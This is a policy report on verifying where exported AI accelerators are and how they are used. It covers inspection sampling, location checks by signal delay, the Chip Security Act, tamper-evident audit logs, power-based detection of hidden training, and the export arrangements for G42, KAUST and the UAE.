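Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, and a thief is likely to take whole servers, so the inspector should check one chip in each of 300 different servers. Checking all eight chips in 38 servers would cover slightly more chips but would have only about a 32 percent chance of finding a missing server. At ten minutes per server, checking 300 servers would take 50 hours, or a little over three working days for two people, excluding travel.

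A gap the size of Megaspeed's would take far less work to find. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips are missing, ten random checks have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The difficulty is getting the sales records and access to the building at the same time.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check can test whether a chip is in roughly the right part of the world without sending anyone there. It uses a landmark, a trusted server in a known place, and works as follows:

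1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its hardware key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and stops the timer.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. If the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the round trip was at most *ct* long, where *c* is the speed of light. The key that signed the reply is therefore within *ct*/2 of the landmark.

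Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 km apart, so even at the speed of light a signal would need 17.3 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore in under 17 milliseconds therefore can't be in Shenzhen, but it could still be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is only about 2,000 km from Singapore.

| Reply time | Greatest possible distance from Singapore | What the reply rules out |
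|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | Hainan and all of mainland China |
| 13 milliseconds | 1,950 km | Hainan and all of mainland China, by a small margin |
| 17 milliseconds | 2,550 km | Shenzhen, but not Hainan |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | Neither |

Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so an actual reply from Shenzhen would probably take at least 25 milliseconds. The test should still use the full speed of light, because a smuggler might find a faster route, such as a radio link.

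An operator can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Delaying the reply or sending the traffic through another country increases *t*, which widens the area where the key could be. The chip can't prepare its answer early because it doesn't have the random number until the landmark sends it.

A slow reply is inconclusive because the network may be congested or the chip may be busy. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, a chip next to the landmark could appear to be up to 1,500 km away. The landmark can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to establish the maximum distance. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the key has to be within range of all of them.

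The method works best for large distances. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites the former engineer Tim Fist, who says it can locate chips at the country level. But some places in different countries are too close together for this. Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centers, is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so signal times to the two differ by a fraction of a millisecond.

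The test locates a key, not necessarily the chip it belongs to. If someone extracted the key, as the TEE.fail researchers did with a server processor, a small device in Singapore could use it to pass the test while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

The test also can't show who is using the chip. A chip in Singapore gives the same reply whether its user is a local hospital or an unauthorized customer logged in from China.

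A smuggler can also stop a chip from responding by blocking its connection to the landmark, and the chip will keep running unless something prevents it from working offline. But some chips in an honestly run data center won't respond either. If 1 percent of 35,000 chips are switched off for repair at any time, 350 won't respond, as many as were missing in the sampling example. An inspector could visit those 350 first instead of choosing from all 35,000. Location checks and inspections are therefore more useful together, provided that inspectors also sample a few of the chips that did respond.

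### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*.

The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone had diverted a chip, as far as practicable. It could use hardware, software or physical checks. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier text, lists four possibilities:

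- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certificates from a company with US headquarters that controls and operates the chips continuously
- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department chooses

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could accept one of these and leave out the rest. The law might therefore never require location checks. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that inspections need only be "periodic". This is a reasonable criticism, because an operator that knows the inspection date can prepare for it. The Commerce Department could fix this in its own rules by requiring short notice and random selection.

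The bill also has limits meant to reassure buyers. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft it examined excludes consumer hardware, does not mandate kill switches, and prohibits features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. More invasive measures, such as slowing a chip remotely, would have to wait for a feasibility study and a review.

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by December 9, 2026. The day before, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote on the defense bill within days. The Business Times confirms that the Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills in the package. The act's final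 wording may differ from the March version.

Political support grew after the Megaspeed revelations and Huang's testimony, and the Senate Banking Committee's chairman backed including the bills. NVIDIA has stopped similar legislation before. In 2025 it led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed another chip measure from that year's defense bill.

### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called a bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that NVIDIA never put this in writing and did not respond to a request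 to confirm it.

Supporters argue the basic technology already exists. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. It says chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so a location check would require little technical change. Trade groups want companies to validate the technology at global scale first. The fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it.

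Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* adds that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. This suggests that a large company can run such a system, but Alphabet controls its data centers and has no reason to evade its own tracking, whereas a check on exported chips has to work even when the operator is trying to defeat it.

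In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A customer diverting chips would have little reason to use it. The tool would be more useful to an exporting state if a license required the customer to run it and the reports went to someone other than the customer.

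The signal-delay test is simple, so feasibility depends mostly on whether someone can maintain landmarks in many countries, update chips that companies have already sold, and investigate failures. If the test wrongly flagged even 0.1 percent of a million chips each month, investigators would have to check 1,000 false alarms.

### Privacy, security and remote shutdown

Supporters say location checks by signal delay can protect privacy and need not enable government surveillance. The claim is plausible if the chip sends only a signed random number, because the reply contains nothing about the user's data or the running program. The landmark's records would still show when the chip was online and which network it used. A competitor or a foreign government could use thousands of these records to estimate the size of a data center and notice when it expanded. The operator in Brazil may therefore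 ask for limits on how long the landmark keeps the records and who can read them.

Any new function that communicates with the outside could also contain a flaw that attackers can exploit. The bill makes the Commerce Department responsible for preventing this, though CSIS qualifies that with "in theory". Designers could reduce the risk by making the location software respond to only one kind of query and accept no commands. A site with no internet connection would need audits or certificates instead, because connecting it to a landmark would weaken the isolation that protects it.

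Remote shutdown causes more concern. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible back doors in its H20 chip, NVIDIA publicly rejected both back doors and kill switches, arguing that hackers would exploit them. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing also criticized all three chip bills in July.

Other buyers have similar reasons to worry, even if they don't intend to resell chips. A government that has required location checks may later ask for a kill switch, which is a separate function. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster wanted regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a chip to have a verified license to operate before it could connect.

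Supporters respond that location checks could benefit foreign buyers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without the checks, BIS has to choose between restricting exports broadly and approving sales that may lead to more smuggling. A buyer that can show where its chips are might get licenses more easily. This is a reasonable trade for an honest operator as long as BIS approves more exports in return, but the bill does not guarantee that it will.

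If the chip needs a valid license to run, an administrative error in Washington could stop service at the Brazilian hospital system that uses the server's model. When a location check fails, by contrast, someone asks the operator to explain. Brazil could reasonably accept location checks while insisting that no one disable a chip without advance notice and a chance to appeal.

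## Auditing in real time

A chip that passes every location check can still be used for work that its export license forbids. Real-time auditability means that an outside party can check activity inside the data center against the rules while it happens, using records that the operator cannot alter without detection.

### Who records, who watches and who judges

Auditing depends on three other activities: logging, monitoring and verification. The engineer who copied a checkpoint at 2:40 a.m. provides an example of each.

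| Activity | Who does it | What they do about the copy | Against what rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The gateway's software | Records the file, its size and its destination | None |
| Monitoring | The site's security staff | Notice that the copy is unusually large | A picture of normal behavior |
| Auditing | Someone independent of the operator | Judges whether she had the right to make it | The contract, the license or the law |
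| Verification | Someone with separate evidence | Looks for the copy in the second cabinet | The operator's own account |

A site can do a great deal of logging and monitoring without any independent auditing, if only the operator's employees see the records.

Guo and Tomlinson write that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots". An auditor might examine a site in March and sign the report in April, after the operator has updated the model twice. Guo and Tomlinson argue that AI systems change too often for this and need "automated, real-time logging at every data touchpoint". They would also have operators track data from its arrival until it influences a model's weights. Tracking data that far is probably too much to ask. A site can record which files a training job read, but the job adjusts billions of weights using all of them, so nobody can readily trace one document's effect.

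Guo and Tomlinson want to offer users, operators and exporters continuous compliance results. These would come from "verification-by-design", which means building tests, monitoring and compliance checks into a data center from the earliest stages. Their draft doesn't specify who would receive the results or who would judge them. It also doesn't mention the host state, which may have the most power to interrupt the reporting.

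Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) uses the same phrase for a site that continuously produces evidence of its compliance, which an independent firm checks. Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm, does this kind of work and discloses its interest.

### What a foreign site would record

Seven kinds of records would cover most of what a license or contract is likely to regulate.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
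|---|---|---|
| Access decisions | Who asked for what, and which rule applied | Whether the person was acting for someone else |
| Attestation results | Whether a server started with approved software | What the software did afterward |
| Job size and duration | Whether a customer exceeded a computing limit | The purpose of the job |
| Movement of weights | How many authorized copies exist, and where | Copies that bypassed the gateway |
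| Outgoing data | The amount, time and destination of each transfer | The content, if the sender encrypted it |
| Maintenance | Which part left and which replaced it | Anything else the technician did |
| Physical entry | Who was in the hall when a server restarted | Whether someone followed them in |

Door, server and attestation records are more useful when auditors read them together. A door opening at 3:05, a server restarting at 3:09 and a failed attestation at 3:12 may each have an innocent explanation, but the sequence justifies a phone call to the site.

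Large training runs use thousands of chips for many days, but job size alone may not reveal them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a party controlling the whole site can split a big job into smaller, innocent-looking ones. An auditor should therefore also check the site's total accelerator-hours. A site with 10,000 accelerators has 240,000 accelerator-hours a day. If the job records account for 190,000 and the repair records for 10,000, the chips should have been idle for the other 40,000.

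### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An operator that keeps its own log can edit it before the auditor arrives. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, so an outsider who holds only the latest hash can detect the edit. However, checking one early entry means recomputing the hash of every later entry, and there could be a million of them.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, shortens the check. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes one for public logs of website certificates and notes that the mechanism could log any kind of data. Suppose a data center's log has four entries: the engineer's approval (A), the finished copy (B), a technician's entry into the hall (C) and a disk replacement (D).

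1. The software hashes each entry, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*.
3. It hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get a single value, the root.
4. The operator sends the root to outsiders, such as the model owner, an assessor and the licensing authority.
5. To prove later that C is in the log, the operator supplies C, *d* and *ab*. The outsider hashes C to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and combines that with *ab*. The result should match the root it already holds.

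If the operator has replaced the technician's name in C, the result will not match. The proof for a log of four entries needs two supplied hashes because the entries are hashed in pairs, and then the two results are hashed together. Each doubling of the log adds one more hash, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n*. Proving one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes with a common 32-byte hash. The auditor doesn't have to see the other entries, many of which may concern other customers.

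The outsider also needs to know that a longer log still contains the old one. If four more entries arrive, the operator supplies the combined hash of the new four. The outsider hashes the old root together with that hash, and the result should match the new root.

The system has two weak points. First, an operator could send one root to the model owner and a different one to the licensing authority, each matching a different version of events. Laurie and colleagues warn that this defeats their auditing method, so the two recipients should compare roots. Second, the operator can change an entry before anyone outside has its root. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, promise protection only for events recorded before the logger turns dishonest. Sending a root every minute would leave a dishonest operator about a minute to change an entry.

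Someone also has to check the logs promptly, because a root left unread for a year protects very little in the meantime. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* notes that these logs allow timely detection when they are part of "a tight feedback loop".

### False and missing entries

As with suppliers' linked records, hashing shows only that nobody changed an entry later, not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If a guard lets a visitor in without a badge, the log will be intact but won't include the visit.

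Requiring a log entry before an action can proceed would prevent some omissions. In the certificate system, the log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt, which is evidence that the log omitted the entry if it never appears. A model owner could likewise refuse to release a decryption key until it holds a receipt for the request. This would work for keys and for file transfers that pass through a gateway, but not for physical tampering with the hardware.

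For everything else, the auditor needs a second source the operator doesn't control. The auditor can compare the telecom company's traffic count with the gateway's, and use a power meter to help check whether those 40,000 accelerator-hours were really idle.

### Reading content or measuring its effects

Reading a customer's prompts, code and data is the surest way to learn what the customer is doing. The logs of queries and answers that Guo and Tomlinson recommend would allow this. But a hospital that uses the data center abroad may be sending patient records, and an auditor who reads them becomes another person who could leak them.

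The law may also forbid live monitoring from abroad. Besides the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Alvarez & Marsal point to data-residency rules in the Gulf, which require certain data to stay in the country. An assessor in Washington who watched a live stream of prompts from Riyadh could put the operator in breach of those rules.

One solution is for the assessor to work inside the host country and send only findings and roots abroad. The operator should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, or an outsider could identify a short entry by hashing likely guesses. The random number also helps when someone has a legal right to have their data deleted. The operator can erase the entry and its random number but keep the hash, and the rest of the log will still pass its checks. But a regulator might treat the remaining hash as personal data.

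*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a compromise in which tamper-evident taps record random samples of the data entering and leaving the accelerators. Taps between servers are easier to install than taps between chips because they handle around 100 gigabytes a second instead of terabytes, but they show less. The samples still include the content of the data, so the parties would have to agree on who keeps them.

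Software could also inspect jobs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses checks that run inside protected memory and confirm facts about a job without revealing its code or data. For example, a check might report only that a training run stayed below a computing limit. Such checks would depend on attestation, which someone with physical access may be able to forge.

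Measuring power, timing or network traffic usually reveals much less than reading content, but it can still expose private information. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that an eavesdropper can infer the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data packets. An auditor who needs to know only whether a chip is training a model should collect coarse measurements, averaged over many users where possible.

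### Recognizing training from the outside

Many proposed rules restrict training more than inference, the everyday running of a finished model. Researchers have tested whether they can tell the two apart without seeing any content. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to look for any departure from declared work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole building's power supply.

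| Measurement | Test conditions | Main result | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, one reading a second | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged | 43–87% accuracy |
| Cable probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 930 five-second recordings, 17 AI models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
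| Cable probe and declared work (Kimpson) | 23.4 hours of recordings, one small model | All 188 hidden training episodes detected | None detected when the reference was faulty |
| Building meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated power data | At least 96% detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |

Training is recognizable because it includes steps that inference does not. For each batch of data, the chip runs the model forward, as in inference, then runs a backward calculation that takes about twice as much computing, and finally updates the weights. The update causes a brief dip in power use. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in rhythm.

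An operator can try to hide training. The most successful disguise against the cable probe was to train only a small set of added weights and scatter the updates among ordinary inference. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Against the building meter, the best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. In a small experiment, training a model to the same standard this way took 93 percent more computing. Hiding training is therefore possible, but the methods researchers have tried so far make it slower or require more computing.

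The right instrument depends on whom the auditor suspects. Built-in readings can help an honest operator catch a customer who is secretly training a model. They are much weaker evidence against the operator, whose software could report false values or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would need tamper-resistant hardware to audit an operator. A cable probe avoids this problem, but the auditor needs access to the machines and would probably have to stay at the site permanently, which the host state would have to allow.

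A building meter is easier to install and guard, but a large battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm of the power draw. An operator may have a legitimate reason to install one, since swings in demand strain the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the battery and the chips.

Unlike the other methods, Kimpson's needs no examples of forbidden work. The auditor records the chip doing everything the operator has declared, and the software flags anything that looks different. An alarm therefore points to undeclared work, which could be training or a harmless scientific calculation that the operator forgot to declare. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which calls for an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

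The reference recording is this method's weak point. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely stopped detecting one of the hidden runs. To cause the same failure, a dishonest operator would need only a minute and a half of unobserved training during the recording, and no alarm would reveal the problem afterward. The auditor should watch the recording session and occasionally run hidden training to check that the monitor still detects it.

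None of these experiments covers a real cluster of thousands of chips. The cable probes monitored a single GPU, Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight at a time, and the building data came from a model of how data centers use power.

### Measuring how much computing took place

A license might limit the amount of computing instead of the type. Power use is an unreliable measure of that amount. Every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

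Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss. Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Suppose an honest operation could cost anywhere from *r*₁ to *r*₂ units of energy, and the cheapest hidden operation costs *q*. The operator can run the declared work at *r*₁, let the auditor assume *r*₂, and spend the difference. As a share of capacity, the hidden work is then at most

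*h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / *q*,

plus an allowance for uncertainty about fans and other overhead. It must also fit into the machine's spare time. If *h* is 0.5, honest operations cost 1.0 to 1.4 units and hidden ones cost 0.8, the operator could hide work equal to a quarter of the machine's capacity.

Measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips gave a worst case of 1.16, which is an upper limit. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41, so a power meter alone cannot enforce a computing quota.

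An auditor who can rerun the declared work under known conditions can estimate its energy use more precisely. With the strictest set of extra conditions, the limit fell to 0.059, or about 6 percent of capacity. Rerunning the work requires the customer's program and probably its data, so this added precision sacrifices some of the confidentiality that the meter was meant to protect.

### Who reads the stream?

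Four parties could plausibly watch the results, and each has a different weakness.

| Reader | Main advantage | Main weakness | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sees the whole site and is already there | Would be reporting on itself | Can block a transfer or stop a job in seconds |
| Chipmaker | Knows how its chips behave at many sites | Profits from selling more of them | Can investigate, or stop supplying the site |
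| Independent assessor | Neither runs the site nor sells the chips | May depend on the operator for its fee | Can report, and stop work only if the contract allows it |
| Licensing authority | Decides what counts as a violation | Has few people abroad and no police powers there | Can suspend the license, usually after an inquiry |

No party should monitor the audit stream alone. The operator has to respond first because nobody else is close enough, but an assessor should receive the same alarms at the same time so that the operator can't quietly dismiss one. The licensing authority needs only the log's roots and the serious cases, because a full stream would overwhelm its staff and give a foreign government a detailed view of the host country's computing.

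Independent assessors already work at some sites under export licenses. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a large program starting from nothing would take 12 to 36 months to reach verified operation, and that getting there would cost a single-digit percentage of the program's total budget. They say the main constraint is a shortage of people who understand export rules, AI security and cloud systems. They also say that accreditation and conflicts of interest among assessors are unresolved.

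### How fast is fast enough?

Chip diversion has taken a long time to come to light. In the Supermicro case, about ten months passed between the alleged shipments to China and the public indictment. NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list 19 months after certifying it. In both cases, someone may have suspected diversion much earlier.

Instruments can be much faster. Kimpson's monitor typically raised an alarm three seconds after hidden training began. How fast an alarm needs to be depends on the harm it is meant to prevent, so this may be too slow in some cases and faster than necessary in others.

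| Event | Time it takes | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a one-terabyte checkpoint at 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | An automatic block at the gateway |
| Extracting a processor's keys by physical attack | Under 45 minutes in one test | A guard or inspector at the site |
| Taking servers out of the country | Days | A surprise inspection or a customs check |
| Training a large model in secret | Weeks or months | Investigators who learn of it within a day or so |

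The volume of records is manageable because the operator can store the raw readings and log only one hash for each minute's batch. Nine readings a second from each of 10,000 accelerators come to nearly 8 billion numbers a day. In early benchmarks, Crosby and Wallach logged more than 1,750 events a second, which is too slow for even one entry per accelerator per second.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work, and the chip was idle for most of that time. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to check, the site would need nearly 570 people working eight-hour shifts. One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, and software could group alarms from the same job. But people clearly could not review every chip's alarms individually.

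The building meter is slower but raises far fewer false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues' stricter test for whole runs raised three in 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, or about one every two years for each site. Against the best disguise, the test caught 44 percent of hidden runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. A day's delay in detection matters little when a training run lasts two months. An auditor could use the building meter to decide when to look at individual chips.

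Real-time auditing requires staff on duty at all hours, even if there are few alarms. An office open 40 hours a week is closed 76 percent of the time, and the Gulf's working day is mostly over before Washington's begins. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness. Alvarez & Marsal warn that governments may set conditions they lack the capacity to verify. They report that some sites are developing AI tools to review activity faster than people can, although those tools would need checking too.

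Software should therefore act alone only where a mistake does little harm. If the gateway wrongly holds a transfer of weights, an engineer waits until someone approves it. Wrongly stopping a training run or a hospital's model does far more harm, so people should make those decisions, and the contract should name who is on call.

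## Continuous checks, approved lists and building at home: the cases of Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Continuous auditing needs instruments, staff and a host state that will admit outside auditors. An exporting state can instead approve certain buyers in advance and let them import chips freely, or it can keep its most sensitive systems at home.

In the Gulf, the United States has tried both continuous checks and approved lists. KAUST, the Saudi university, runs the GPU partition of its Shaheen III supercomputer under a US export license, and an outside firm checks its compliance. G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, also needed a license until July 2026, when BIS put it on a list of buyers that can import AI chips without one.

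### The arrangements at KAUST and G42

Alvarez & Marsal's July 2026 paper gives the fullest account of both projects, but the firm discloses an interest in each. The Commerce Department approved it as KAUST's third-party security consultant, and its team helped design and build G42's controls while working for another company. The firm is therefore partly judging its own team's work when it calls the projects successful.

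KAUST's controls come directly from the conditions of the export license. The university added checks on AI models, end uses and data to the work of a multidisciplinary committee that had evaluated computing projects since 2009, which was easier than building a new system. The consultant's role is to help from the design stage onward, monitor compliance continuously and report its findings.

G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a part of its computing system with stricter rules. The company says this environment has physical and digital access controls, staff screening, continuous logging, and measures that separate it from the rest of G42's systems. It also says the US and Emirati governments guided the design.

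In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limited each company to the equivalent of 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips and made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* states that the Regulated Technology Environment would govern G42's chips.

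Alvarez & Marsal say KAUST's system relies on its institutions and G42's on automation. A committee can ask a scientist about an odd proposal, but it could not review thousands of commercial jobs a day. Software can handle that volume, though it will probably miss problems nobody programmed it to look for.

G42 has also proposed a "Common Operating Picture", which would continuously show where its regulated chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. In March 2026 the US State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the Common Operating Picture, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

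### Six pillars

Alvarez & Marsal divides the controls such a site needs into six "pillars". The last column of the table shows how the earlier findings about foreign sites apply to each pillar.

| Pillar | What the operator does | What stays difficult abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Data center and infrastructure security | Controls entry with biometrics, divides the network and follows NIST standards | The operator still has physical custody of the machines |
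| Customer access, identity and use | Approves each project before giving access, then monitors it | An approved customer may be working for somebody else |
| Personnel and insider threats | Screens staff and watches for unusual behavior | Local law may forbid some background checks |
| Ownership and foreign influence | Discloses its owners and screens investors | The host state may be one of the owners |
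| Supply chain and asset life cycle | Tracks hardware by serial number until disposal, and controls trained weights | Many small parts have no serial number |
| Monitoring, reporting and certification | Reports problems and admits an independent assessor | The assessor needs the host's permission to be there |

The firm would apply all this only to large or risky projects. A small company renting a few chips in a trusted country might only need to supply signed statements about its systems.

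The main argument for continuous checks is that conditions at a site can change after approval. A Chinese company can buy an approved customer, a guard can take a bribe, and someone can remove a server by truck. A check made before the sale cannot detect these events, but a consultant at the site might.

### Did the controls work?

Alvarez & Marsal point out that KAUST met the deadlines of the manufacturer, BIS and its own research plan. The GPU partition is the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East and ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. This is reasonable evidence that strict controls did not stop the machine from doing useful research, but it does not show that they would stop a spy. The paper does not report how many users KAUST refused, how many violations the monitors found, or whether anyone tested the monitors by staging a violation.

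The evidence from G42 is weaker. The paper cites two AI models, Med42 for medicine and Jais 2 for Arabic. Med42 came out in October 2023, two years before the Commerce Department's approval, and Jais 2 came out only a few weeks after the approval. The paper also cites the world ranking of a G42 supercomputer, but that machine is in Buffalo, New York, so its ranking does not show how well the controls work in Abu Dhabi. The State Department's statement, which comes from outside the consulting firm, confirms only that the environment is running.

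A staged test would be more informative. BIS could have a researcher with a valid account start a forbidden job on a random date, then measure how long the site takes to detect it and check whether the consultant reports it.

Alvarez & Marsal acknowledge that both projects had unusual advantages, including the support of heads of state, several years for design and individually negotiated licenses. For other programs, their cost estimate of a single-digit percentage could mean $100 million to $900 million on a $10 billion project. Their longest time estimate, 36 months, is also longer than the 22 months it took to build a large data center in the UAE before the war, so a buyer that started the program and the building together might finish the building before it could use it.

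### The approved list of July 2026

BIS published its rule on the UAE on July 14, 2026, with effect from July 10. According to the text in the Federal Register, three groups can now receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a license:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42.**
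- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, but the purchaser and any middleman do not have to be. If G42 sold its servers to an unlisted company in Dubai, the transfer would need a license.

An approved list is quick and predictable. The United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI in May 2025, but the Commerce Department did not approve any chips for G42 until November. Under the new rule, a company applying to join the list should get a decision within 30 days. BIS can examine a few large buyers thoroughly, and those buyers have a strong reason to comply because BIS could remove them from the list.

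BIS expects only about 50 fewer license applications a year and values the hours saved at $950. For a company spending billions of dollars, the main benefit is knowing that the chips will arrive.

G42's approval is temporary. BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become American companies by April 6, 2027, or they will have to apply to stay on the list. The binding text is slightly stricter than this explanation: the approval expires on that date unless BIS issues a notice. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as April 10, but *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (Steptoe, 2026) gives April 6, as the published rule does. The regulation still had the April 6 date when CustomsMobile (2026) checked it on August 26.

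The rule does not define an American company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). That would give US authorities more power over the company, but the servers would still be in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati law.

### How much did the rule remove?

Lawyers and critics describe the rule differently. Just Security argues that it gives G42 "near-unfettered access" to the best American AI technology. Egan and colleagues emphasize its limits, and Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) objects to press reports that described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as license-free for the whole country. The text supports both views, because the rule changes a great deal for G42 but little for an unlisted Emirati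 company that wants AI chips.

| | G42 under the November 2025 approval | G42 under the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | No limit |
| Security and reporting | "Rigorous" requirements, not spelled out in the announcement | None specific to G42, though exporters must keep records |
| Remote use from China | Limited by the license, according to Just Security | No limit in this rule |
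| Forbidden uses and users | General export rules apply | The same rules apply, apart from some on missiles |
| End date | Not in the announcement | April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it |

Under the general rules in the fourth row, an exporter still needs a license if it knows that the chips are for certain weapons programs or for a company on a US restricted list, even when G42 is the buyer. But these rules depend largely on what the exporter knows, and the July rule does not require a consultant at the site to find out.

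The rule does not mention the conditions in licenses that BIS had already issued, but US export regulations generally release exporters and foreign recipients from a license's conditions once the same goods no longer need a license. Just Security therefore seems right that the earlier security conditions have lapsed, including for the first chips that G42 received. The same reasoning applies to American companies on the list, such as Microsoft. Its president, Brad Smith, had said the company met "very strict conditions" to get its earlier approval, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

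In its response to the rule, G42 promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards". It may well do so, since it needs BIS's goodwill to stay on the list after April. Its suppliers can also write the old conditions into their contracts. But G42 can drop any voluntary safeguard that becomes inconvenient.

BIS has since restored part of what the July rule removed. The July text does not mention customers who only rent computing time, which left a way for Chinese companies to use chips in Abu Dhabi. The November 2026 rule on rented chips now covers large customers who rent, but only if the exporter knows about them. That coverage is narrower than a license condition that binds the operator, because an exporter may not know whom G42 serves a year after delivery.

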